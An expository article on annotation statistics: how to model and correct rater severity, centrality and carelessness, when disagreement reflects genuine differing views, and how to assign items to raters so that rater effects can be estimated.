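# Separating rater effects from true labels in human annotation

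## What a rater adds to a label

In human annotation, people assign labels to texts, images or other material. Researchers use the labels to train computer models, compare models, or count what a large collection contains. Each thing labeled is called an item, and each person who labels it is called a rater. Language models now do some of this work too, and they are also called raters.

A label depends partly on the item and partly on who gave it. The true label is the category or quality an item has under the labelling instructions, whoever rates it. A rater effect is one rater's systematic tendency to shift labels regardless of the item, such as marking everything a point lower than colleagues would. Psychologists were describing such tendencies by 1920, and researchers in educational testing have since developed many of the methods for estimating them.

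The three main kinds of annotation are scores (the quality of a summary, from 1 to 7), categories (whether a scan shows a fracture) and pairwise choices (which of two answers is better). Developers of language models use pairwise choices to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter observe in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026) that sorting items into categories tends to be objective, while rating quality and choosing the better answer tend to be subjective.

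The kind of annotation affects which rater effects can appear. A rater who is harsh by a constant amount lowers every score, but in a pairwise choice the harshness applies equally to both answers and cancels out. Other tendencies still affect pairwise choices. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists two that researchers have documented in language models acting as raters: favouring an answer because of its position, and favouring the longer one.

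### The parts of a score

Scores are the easiest case to write down. If rater *j* scores item *i*, a simple model of the result is

$$y_{ij} = q_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the item, $r_j$ is the rater effect (positive for a lenient rater, negative for a harsh one) and $e_{ij}$ is noise, which is everything left over, such as distraction, fatigue and chance differences in how a rater reads a sentence. Noise averages zero over many ratings. If a rater who is lenient by 1 point scores an answer of quality 5 and the noise is −0.3, the score is 5.7.

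Scores alone show only how harsh raters are relative to each other. If every item's quality were a point higher and every rater a point harsher, the scores would be the same, so the scores are not enough to determine whether one rater is too harsh or the other too lenient. That requires either a trusted outside label or a convention, such as setting the average rater effect to zero.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, applied an equation of this form to 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Human reviewers had scored the recordings in batches, roughly one every two weeks. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Most of the rest was variation between interviews, which they treated as noise because their equation tracks the agent's quality in each batch rather than in each interview.

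### Tendencies of raters and of items

Severity is a tendency to score lower than others would on the same items; its opposite is leniency. A severe rater gives a 3 to an essay that most colleagues would give a 4. In the interview data, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index, but the gap varied by measure. The stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on latency (how long the agent paused) but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation, and reported critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings against the other's 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito found that the two reviewers disagreed mostly on questions of degree and agreed on whether an event such as a video freeze had occurred.

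The size of severity effects depends a good deal on who the raters are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models that scored student essays and found that their severity spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On a second set of essays, the models' spread was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) note that some research finds no widespread large effects among the career raters who mark big educational tests. They expect more problems in AI work, where rater pools can be smaller and less well trained, so a few unusual raters have more influence on the results.

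Centrality is a tendency to use the middle of the scale, as when a rater on a 1–7 scale only gives 3, 4 or 5. It does not fit the simple sum above, because the shift depends on the item. A rater who halves every distance from the midpoint of 4 turns a 7 into a 5.5 and a 1 into a 2.5, and so looks harsh on good items and lenient on bad ones. Such a rater may have an average severity of zero and still halve the difference between two systems' scores. The opposite tendency, extremity, exaggerates differences.

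With categories, the usual problem is confusion, where a rater regularly gives one category's label to items that belong to another, for example by labeling sarcastic comments "friendly". A single accuracy figure doesn't show the direction of these mistakes. Two raters may both be right 80% of the time, but one misses hate speech while the other applies the label to comments that aren't hate speech. A confusion matrix shows this difference by listing how often a rater assigns each label to items in each true category.

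Careless raters pay little or no attention to the item. A worker might answer "neither side" to every post to finish sooner. When researchers inspected the labels collected for *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, they found several prolific workers who had not read the posts and were labelling at random or by a fixed rule. Random answers add noise and blur the differences between items, while a fixed rule pushes every item towards the same label.

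Some disagreement comes from the items. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that the bird or the cage can talk, and careful raters may split on it. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate item difficulty from stable rater tendencies and momentary noise. They found that the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, although they identified ambiguity partly from the labels themselves. Difficulty can be mistaken for a rater effect when a rater happens to receive an unusual number of hard items.

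### Why more ratings may not help

Averaging more ratings reduces noise. If the noise in individual ratings has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in an average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1, and in an average of 10,000 it is 0.01. Rater effects do not shrink in the same way, because an average contains each rater's effect multiplied by that rater's share of the ratings, and collecting more ratings in the same proportions does not change those shares.

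Suppose that two systems, A and B, both produce answers of quality 5. One rater is lenient and adds a point, and another is harsh and takes a point off. The lenient rater supplies 80% of the ratings for A, and the harsh rater supplies 80% of the ratings for B. The expected averages are then

- System A: 5 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = 5.6
- System B: 5 + (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × −1) = 4.4

The systems are equal, but their raw means differ by 1.2 points, and collecting more ratings the same way would not close the gap. It would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer, making the false gap look certain. If each rater had supplied half of the ratings for each system, both means would be 5. Rater effects can also average out over many raters if they are assigned at random, but this depends on the number of raters and how evenly they share the work, not on the total number of ratings.

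Something similar happened in the interview data. The stricter reviewer joined in May and scored roughly half of each later batch. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who scored each interview, the rise was 0.48. The change of reviewers had lowered the raw average by 0.34, so most of the improvement did not show in the firm's own averages. The adjustment assumes that the interviews in different batches were comparable, which could not be confirmed from the recordings.

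### Majority vote

When labels are categories, majority vote replaces averaging, and each item takes the label that most of its raters chose. If three raters each label a yes-or-no item correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five raters it is right 94% of the time.

Majority vote is often good enough. Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, reports that it performs very well when items have five or more labels and the great majority of workers are good, and that most of the more elaborate models do worse in those conditions. The models beat simple methods only when items have three labels or fewer, or when many workers are unreliable. Large annotation tasks commonly meet the first of these conditions because, as Eckman and colleagues note, they typically collect about three labels per item.

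Majority vote fails when raters share a tendency to make the same error, and adding raters makes the wrong label more likely. If an animal is so well camouflaged that each rater has a 40% chance of spotting it, a majority of three raters will spot it about 35% of the time, and a majority of twenty only about 13% of the time.

*Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* (Varela-Jaramillo, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2025) compares volunteers' labels with expert labels on 4,345 aerial photographs. Each photograph was seen by 20 or 30 volunteers, who looked for iguanas. Their majority vote matched the experts on 97%, 93% and 95% of images in the project's three phases. Counting an iguana as present whenever at least five volunteers had marked one raised agreement to 98%, 97% and 97%. The researchers suspect that the hard images needed skilled volunteers,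 who were rare and were outvoted by the others.

Those percentages make both methods look better than they are, since about 90% of the images contained no iguana and a rater who never marked one would have scored about 90%. The five-vote rule was right 68%, 94% and 70% of the time on images with iguanas, and 99.6% of the time on empty images. The crowd's errors were mostly missed iguanas, which can't be seen from overall accuracy.

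### What agreement statistics miss

Most projects have no expert labels to compare with, so they report how far raters agree with each other. The plainest measure is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. Since two raters who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree often without much skill, researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

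$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random, at his or her own usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news articles that may trigger cognitive biases, two raters checked 50 articles for appeals to the bandwagon effect. One marked three articles and the other four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50, or 90%. Chance agreement at those rates is (0.06 × 0.08) + (0.94 × 0.92), or about 0.87, which makes kappa only 0.23. The low kappa is reasonable because these counts imply that only one article was marked by both raters, and the other 44 agreements were on articles that neither marked.

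*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is derived from an assumed model of how raters would have allocated their labels, not observed, so a different model gives a different result. For these same articles, Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that some researchers prefer for rare categories, puts chance agreement at about 0.13 and comes out at roughly 0.89. A kappa or an AC1 is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

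A more basic limitation for studying rater effects is that kappa-type measures do not distinguish systematic bias from random error, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Suppose two pairs of raters each judge 100 items and disagree on 20. In the first pair, each rater says "yes" on ten of the disagreements and "no" on the other ten. In the second, the same rater says "yes" all 20 times. If the agreed items are divided equally between "yes" and "no", kappa is 0.60 for the first pair and 0.62 for the second, so the pair with a consistent difference in leniency scores slightly higher.

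Correlation also misses constant differences between raters. If one rater gives four answers scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another gives the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is exactly 1, even though the second rater always scores two points lower. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, therefore treats correlation as a measure of association, not of reliability in the strict sense. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between items. One version ignores constant differences between raters and gives 1 for these scores, while another penalises them and gives 0.45. The two-point difference doesn't matter if the aim is to rank answers that both raters scored, but it can determine the outcome if 4 is the pass mark or if the raters scored different answers.

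### How the work is spread over raters

Crowd raters rarely label equal numbers of items, although raters in textbook examples usually do. In the iguana project, 13,988 volunteers made 1,375,201 classifications. Of the volunteers, 86% made fewer than 50 each, while 174 made more than 1,000 each and the ten most active supplied 18% of all classifications. Some of the smallest contributors may be the same person counted twice, because the website identified visitors who had not logged in only by their IP address.

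The uneven split of work seen with the iguanas also appears in other projects. In *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers*, a project on photographs of tuberculosis drug tests, almost half of the 9,372 volunteers did ten classifications or fewer, and ten people did about 13% of the work. The split can be uneven in smaller groups too. The 170 raters in *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, averaged 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5. It also occurs in paid work. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that one of the 84 workers who wrote questions for a science quiz dataset produced 24% of them, although writing questions is a different job from labelling them.

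A large crowd averages out rater effects less well when a few people do much of the work. If rater effects are independent and similar in size, their influence on an overall average depends on the sum of the squared shares of the work, and a few large shares dominate that sum. Because of the ten busiest iguana volunteers alone, the 13,988 average out their tendencies no better than about 316 people doing equal amounts of work. Most of the volunteers did far less, which makes their individual habits the hardest to measure. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, ten ratings fix a rater's severity only to within about 0.3 either way, even when the quality of every item is already known.

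## Deciding whether there is one true label to recover

Removing a rater effect makes sense only if the effect is an error, as when a volunteer keeps missing iguanas. But when people judge whether jokes are offensive, a rater who marks more of them offensive than colleagues do may simply find more of them offensive. Removing that difference would then remove the opinion the researchers wanted to collect.

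Some disagreement comes from missing information rather than from mistakes or opinions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin decided", where raters have to guess whether to label Berlin as a place or a government unless the instructions tell them. Another example is a post containing a reclaimed slur, which nobody can judge without knowing who wrote it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. These can look alike in the data but need different remedies. High agreement doesn't rule them out, because raters may all misread a vague instruction in the same way.

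### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Whether an item has one true label depends largely on what the raters were asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply one stated belief, such as a platform's hate speech policy, even if they disagree with it. Descriptive instructions ask for each rater's own view.

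The choice between prescriptive and descriptive instructions limits what researchers can do with the labels afterwards. Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Researchers can therefore correct errors, combine the labels into one per item, and train a model to apply the guidelines. Under descriptive instructions, they can study how views vary and train models to predict individual raters' labels or the spread of opinion. A majority vote would discard this variation, and agreement statistics would show how subjective the task is but not how well the raters did it. Descriptive labels also need many raters from the right population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

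To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

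Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Agreement rose only with the detailed guidelines. Raters given just a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions, and the posts that caused disagreement within each group did not differ systematically between the two groups.

This makes low agreement in existing datasets hard to interpret. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, as typical of subjective tasks. Such low agreement could reflect real differences of opinion or insufficiently detailed instructions. The remedy depends on the cause. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) recommends tighter definitions and tie-breaking rules where the criteria are unclear, and several labels per item where the evidence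 supports more than one category.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Raters' judgments of offensiveness and safety often vary with who they are. Röttger and colleagues cite research finding that non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and another study where people in eight countries differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is but agreed on how harmful support for mass murder is. Preferences between a chatbot's answers vary too, since one person may want information and another comfort.

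Combining such labels can erase a minority's view. Suppose 20% of raters recognise a phrase as an insult to their group and the rest see nothing wrong with it. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it an insult only about 10% of the time. Later steps can make this worse, because shrinkage pulls estimates for unusual raters towards the average and data cleaning may remove dissenters.

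The main reply is that one can respect people's opinions without taking every number they give at face value. Two people may agree on which comments are worst and which should be removed, yet one uses the whole 1–7 scale and the other never goes above 5. The gap between their scores then comes from habit rather than a difference of opinion. Random clicking expresses no opinion. Chew and colleagues also count momentary lapses as noise, even where each rater may have a separate truth.

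Severity is harder to classify, because where a rater draws the line can be part of their opinion. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten raters judged whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments on immigration was racist. One rater marked 379 comments as racist and another marked 1,575. A statistical model sorted the raters into groups of six and four, each with its own ranking of the comments from least to most racist. The two rankings correlated at 0.60, and the groups disagreed mostly about political commentary.

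Raters also differed considerably within each group. In the group of six, the rater most ready to see racism had a 50% chance of marking an average comment as racist, while the most reluctant rater reached 50% only for a comment about 1.4 standard deviations worse. Sorting raters into groups did not remove these differences in severity, although a single correction for severity would have missed the split between the groups. The model also cannot distinguish a high threshold from inattention, because it assumes that every judgement was genuine.

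### Asking raters to check themselves

One way to separate mistakes from real differences is to show raters their own labels again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, where raters decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items, with more than one label allowed, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it judged that their own explanation for it made sense.

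In one item, the first statement said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation. That label therefore counted as an error, although two of the other three raters accepted it. Two raters said that the first statement neither supports nor contradicts the second because it sets no upper limit. They stood by that label, and the other raters accepted it.

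The raters had given 878 different labels to the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50. Many items still had more than one valid label, and the average across all items was 1.5.

Labels that few raters chose were often valid. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors. That is well above the 15% expected by chance, but deleting those 100 labels would have removed more valid labels than errors. The method also misses some errors, because a rater who misunderstands the task in the same way both times will approve the mistake.

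### Testing for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to test whether raters were aiming at one shared truth. In their framework, a rater's tendency to label an item correctly is

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_i + \beta_i + \rho_j + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_i$ represents the true label of item *i*, $\beta_i$ the item's difficulty, $\rho_j$ the stable tendency of rater *j*, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ momentary noise on occasion *t*. A further step turns this tendency into a probability. If raters can have different truths, $\mu_i$ becomes $\mu_i + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's fit with the item, meaning that person's own settled reading of it. A single label cannot separate a settled reading from a momentary slip, so researchers need repeated judgements, which few datasets have.

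They first assumed a shared truth and counted any label that departed from the consensus as an error. Errors then varied more between items (variance 0.55) than between raters (0.09) or occasions (0.05). The occasion figure is weak evidence about momentary noise, because the two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label, one of which took the explanation into account.

They then assumed that each rater has their own true label for an item, and counted an error only when raters rejected their own explanations. The variance between raters rose to 1.41, and the variance between items fell almost to zero. Ambiguous items, which had sharply raised the odds of departing from the consensus, now lowered the odds of an error by about a third. Raters tended to stand by their readings of items they disagreed on. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since when raters split between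 two defensible readings, some must depart from the consensus even if they all stand by their explanations.

The test itself looks at who accepts whose labels. If rater *k* judges a label that rater *j* gave to item *i*, the log odds of acceptance are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + a_i + b_j + c_k + d_{jk}$$

$\alpha$ sets the overall level of acceptance, and the other terms adjust it for the item, the labeller, the judge and the pair of raters. The pair term is high when two people accept each other's labels more than you would expect from their general habits. Chew and colleagues expect the variance between items to be much larger than the other variances if there is a shared truth, and the labeller and pair variances to be much larger than the variance between items if truths are individual.

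| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of raters | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

They conclude that individual truths describe the task better. By their own criterion, however, the result is mixed, because the variances for labellers and pairs are both well below the variance for items. The largest variance is between judges, but a judge who rejects more labels overall may just be stricter, which is an ordinary severity effect.

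The pair term is the best evidence for different readings, and it accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the table. Even that may be an overestimate, because in four of the 16 pairs raters are judging themselves, and a general preference for one's own work would increase the term. Chew and colleagues also point out that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training. The study had only four raters and used items chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so it demonstrates a method more than it establishes what natural language inference is like in general.

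### Preferences that may not exist

A model with a separate true label for each rater still assumes that each rater has a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the labels used to train reward models don't reflect settled views. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or gave different answers when the wording changed. They divide responses into four types: non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them; preferences constructed on the spot; artifacts of the task, such as misreading it; and genuine preferences.

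Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, one person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Subtracting that rater's average severity would not reduce the 90-point spread. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' judgement of whether the content could support a preference. Scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of all pairs of near-identical exchanges.

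In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, a rater's scores for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the scores of a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much, so severity may explain some of the link between consistency and higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

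They accept that unstable answers can still be informative. Someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a model can use that. They suggest giving raters a small set of repeated items to see how stable their answers are. Repeated items would not reveal differences in interpretation, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent.

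### Evaluating without a single truth

Researchers can also test a classifier without deciding on one label per item. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring it against one rater at a time and averaging the results. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" for any given item, and a classifier always says "yes". It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It would score about 65% against the majority vote of three people and nearly 100% against that of a very large panel, although no more people agree with it.

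To put such scores in context, they propose rater equivalence, the number of human raters needed to match a classifier's score. They hold out one rater's label for each item and score the classifier on how well it predicts those labels. They then predict the same labels from one other rater, then two, then three, until the human panel scores as well as the classifier.

A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments performed about as well as a panel of 7.63 raters after its probabilities were calibrated, and 4.24 before. A classifier of news credibility was worth 0.48 of a rater, which is like asking one person about 48% of the items and guessing from the overall average for the rest. Reddit's net upvotes predicted which of two images people preferred about as well as a panel of 2.39 raters. Combining the panel's labels crudely raises that figure to 11.41, because the panel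 then predicts less accurately and needs more raters to match the upvotes.

Rater equivalence treats every label as an honest judgement and ignores who gave it, so careless raters distort it, and an unrepresentative pool makes the result apply to the wrong people. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against individual raters when there is no objective truth, or when missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. If there is an objective truth and all mistakes are equally harmful, they advise establishing the truth for at least some items, for example from biopsies, because no panel size guarantees the right score.

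### Choosing between correction and modelling

Unclear instructions should be fixed first, since no model can recover a distinction that raters were never asked to make. Whether to assume one true label then depends on what disagreement between two careful raters would mean.

| If two careful raters disagree | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is wrong under the instructions | Fractures on a scan; breaches of a written policy | Correct for rater effects and estimate one label per item |
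| Both may be right, and each answer can stand as given | "Do you find this hateful?"; a choice between two answers | Model each rater or group, and remove only careless or unstable responses |
| Both may be right, but they may use the scale differently | Harm from 0 to 100; quality from 1 to 7 | Do both: adjust for use of the scale, then keep the differences that remain |

When doing both, it is safer to estimate each rater's use of the scale from items on which opinions rarely differ, such as plainly harmless and grossly harmful requests. An adjustment estimated from contested items may remove differences of opinion along with differences in how raters use the scale.

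The same labels can need different treatment for different purposes. If the aim is to report how many people consider a comment racist, each person's threshold for calling it racist is part of the answer and should not be adjusted for. If the aim is to rank comments by how racist each group finds them, differences in threshold within a group interfere with the ranking, and a model should adjust for them while keeping the groups separate.

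## Assigning items so that rater effects can be estimated

A model can separate harsh raters from poor items only if the raters' items overlap. Suppose rater A scores two answers 5 and 6, and rater B scores two different answers 3 and 4. Two explanations fit these scores equally well:

| Explanation | A's offset | Quality of A's items | B's offset | Quality of B's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raters are alike and A had better items | 0 | 5, 6 | 0 | 3, 4 |
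| A is lenient, B is harsh and the items are alike | +1 | 4, 5 | −1 | 4, 5 |

The offset is the rater effect $r_j$ in the model of a score. Adding 1 to A's offset and subtracting 1 from the quality of A's items leaves every predicted score unchanged, because for any constant *c*

$$(q_i - c) + (r_j + c) = q_i + r_j$$

Collecting a thousand more answers from each rater would not remove the ambiguity if the raters still had no items in common. A more elaborate model may yield one explanation, but only because of its assumptions. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, warns that in this situation the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

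A single answer scored by both raters is enough to estimate how much harsher one is than the other. If A gives it a 6 and B gives it a 4, the best estimate is that B is 2 points harsher, though this is rough because it rests on one item.

### Connectedness and the zero point

The general condition is that the ratings form a connected graph. The graph has a point for each rater, a point for each item and a line for each rating, and it is connected if you can get from any point to any other along the lines. Two raters therefore don't need to share an item, as long as other raters and items link them.

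MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, prove that the offsets and qualities have a unique best fit, apart from one constant, exactly when this graph is connected. If the graph falls into several pieces, each piece has its own free constant. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) therefore recommends finding the pieces before fitting, which a standard algorithm can do. Comparisons within a piece remain valid, but comparisons between pieces are meaningless without a further assumption.

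Even with a connected graph, the rater offsets need a fixed zero point. MacKay and colleagues point out that the usual convention of making the offsets sum to zero can shift the overall level of the scores. If a lenient rater gives 90 ratings and a rater who is 2 points harsher gives 10, the offsets are +1 and −1, and correcting for them lowers the overall average by 0.8. Weighting each offset by the rater's number of ratings makes the offsets +0.2 and −1.8, which leaves the average unchanged. The items rank the same either way, but the choice matters if there is a pass mark.

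Connectedness isn't always sufficient. Models for yes-or-no or ordered labels also need some variation in the labels, since a rater who says "yes" to everything could be any amount more lenient than the others. Adding terms to a model can also create ambiguities. In an example from Winsteps, a model has one term for a student and another for the student's gender, so there is no way to determine how much of the student's ability belongs to each. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish may have had this problem when they tried to add a term for each summarisation system to a model of summary quality, but they report only that identification problems made the model impossible to estimate.

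These problems are easiest to fix if found before labelling starts. Winsteps suggests running the analysis on dummy data that follow the planned assignment, and again while ratings are coming in. If one panel has rated only the boys and another only the girls, some raters can still switch panels.

### The cost of weak links

If A and B share one item, its quality cancels when you subtract one score from the other:

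$$y_A - y_B = (r_A - r_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

With noise variance $s^2$ in each rating, this estimate of the gap between the two raters has variance $2s^2$. If B shares a different item with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of two such estimates and has variance $4s^2$. For raters *L* links apart, with one shared item per link and no other route between them,

$$\text{Var}(\text{estimated gap}) = 2Ls^2$$

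When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is 1.4 points for neighbouring raters and 4.5 points for raters ten links apart, which is most of the range of a 1–7 scale. Sharing *m* items at each link divides the variance of the estimate by *m*.

Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, give a rule for more complicated patterns that comes from the theory of experiments such as crop trials. If we treat each rating as a 1-ohm wire between a rater and an item, the variance of the estimated gap between two raters is the electrical resistance between them times $s^2$. The resistance, and so the variance, is lower when there are more routes between the two raters or the routes are shorter.

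Under this rule, two connected designs can give very different variances. In *There’s More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater was linked back to the first to form a ring. For a single rating question, the estimated difference between two raters on opposite sides of the ring has variance $24.75s^2$. If the same 396 ratings were assigned at random, still with two raters per piece, the variance for a typical pair of raters would be about $1.5s^2$.

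Correcting for a rater's offset can add more error than it removes if the offset is poorly estimated. Suppose raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Without correction, the difference in severity between two raters adds error with variance 0.5 to a comparison of their items. Correction replaces this with error of variance $2L/m$, where $L$ is the number of links in the chain connecting the raters and $m$ is the number of shared items per link. This is smaller only if $m > 4L$. Shrinking the estimated offsets reduces the harm from a poor correction, but it can't replace the information that more shared items would provide.

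MacKay and colleagues tested the simple offset model on data adapted from a university's grant competition, in which 11 assessors marked 43 proposals and each proposal received two marks. The assessors' estimated offsets ranged from −20.7 to +14.6 on what appears to be a 100-point scale, and correcting for them changed four of the ten winners. But the corrected values had a typical uncertainty of about 8 points, and only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. The researchers also compared the models formally, but could not establish whether correcting the marks was better than simply averaging them.

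Two marks per item worked much better in their simulation, where 15 assessors marked 3,000 items. Correction reduced the average error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, whereas simple averaging needed more than six assessors. The main difference is that the simulation had 400 marks per assessor with two marks per item, while the grant competition had only about eight. The simulated scores also came from the additive model that the correction assumes, except that they were cut off at 0 and 100.

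Weak links can also make raters look more different than they are, because errors in the estimated offsets increase the spread of the estimates. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) reports a substantial bias of this kind in estimates of teachers' effects. Estimation error may also explain some of the wide range among the grant assessors.

### Four ways to assign the work

Suppose 60 raters have to label 1,000 items and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares four designs using the rule above.

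| Design | Total ratings | Ratings per item | Standard error of the gap between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: everyone rates everything | 60,000 | 60 | 0.04 |
| Random overlap: three raters per item, 50 items per rater | 3,000 | 3 | About 0.24 |
| Batched: 20 fixed teams of three, 50 items per team | 3,000 | 3 | 0.20 within a team, impossible to estimate between teams |
| Anchor items: everyone rates the same 20, and one person rates each of the rest | 2,180 | 1 (60 for anchors) | 0.32 |

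In a crossed design, the same raters label every item, so constant differences in severity cancel when items are compared, without any correction. Each item also has enough ratings to study how opinion on it varies. Such datasets are rare because they are expensive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses one called DICES 350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, giving 43,050 judgements per question.

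A cheaper option is to have each rater score everything being compared, but only for some of the items. In the summarisation data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater's constant severity largely cancels out when the systems are compared.

Random overlap estimates severity well for the number of ratings it requires, and it gives several opinions on each item. How many ratings can be dropped depends on what else connects the remaining ones. *Judging Plans and Facets*, a 1997 note by John Michael Linacre, compares three plans for 12 judges marking three essays by each of 32 students. The crossed plan takes 1,152 ratings, a plan with rotating overlap takes 180, and a minimal plan takes 96. In the minimal plan each essay is marked only once, but a student's three essays go to different judges, so the judges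 are linked through the students. This works only if a student's ability carries over from one essay to another, and the estimates are imprecise.

Assigning items in batches is convenient because a group of raters can finish a block of work together. Pandita and colleagues describe a dataset of 107,620 social media comments labelled by 17,280 people, in which the same raters labelled every comment in a batch of 20. Batches stay linked if people work on several of them with changing colleagues. If each person does only one batch, or teams never mix, each batch or team is disconnected from the others. Pandita and colleagues also found that accounting for batches raised the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart.

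It isn't settled whether a rater should share a few items with many colleagues or many items with a few. Under the resistance rule, spreading the overlap widely is better once there are more than a few raters. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found slightly larger standard errors when raters shared one examinee with each of many colleagues than when they shared many examinees with two. The way standard errors are calculated may explain part of the conflict. According to Winsteps, the standard errors reported by Facets do not change even when the data are completely disconnected, so they cannot show the precision lost when raters are linked in a long chain.

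### Choosing anchor items

Anchor items suit projects that can collect only one rating for most items. DeMars and colleagues found that when only some examinees had more than one rater, standard errors were smallest when all raters scored the same linking set. However, each ordinary item's label still depends on one person's noisy judgement and gives no information about disagreement.

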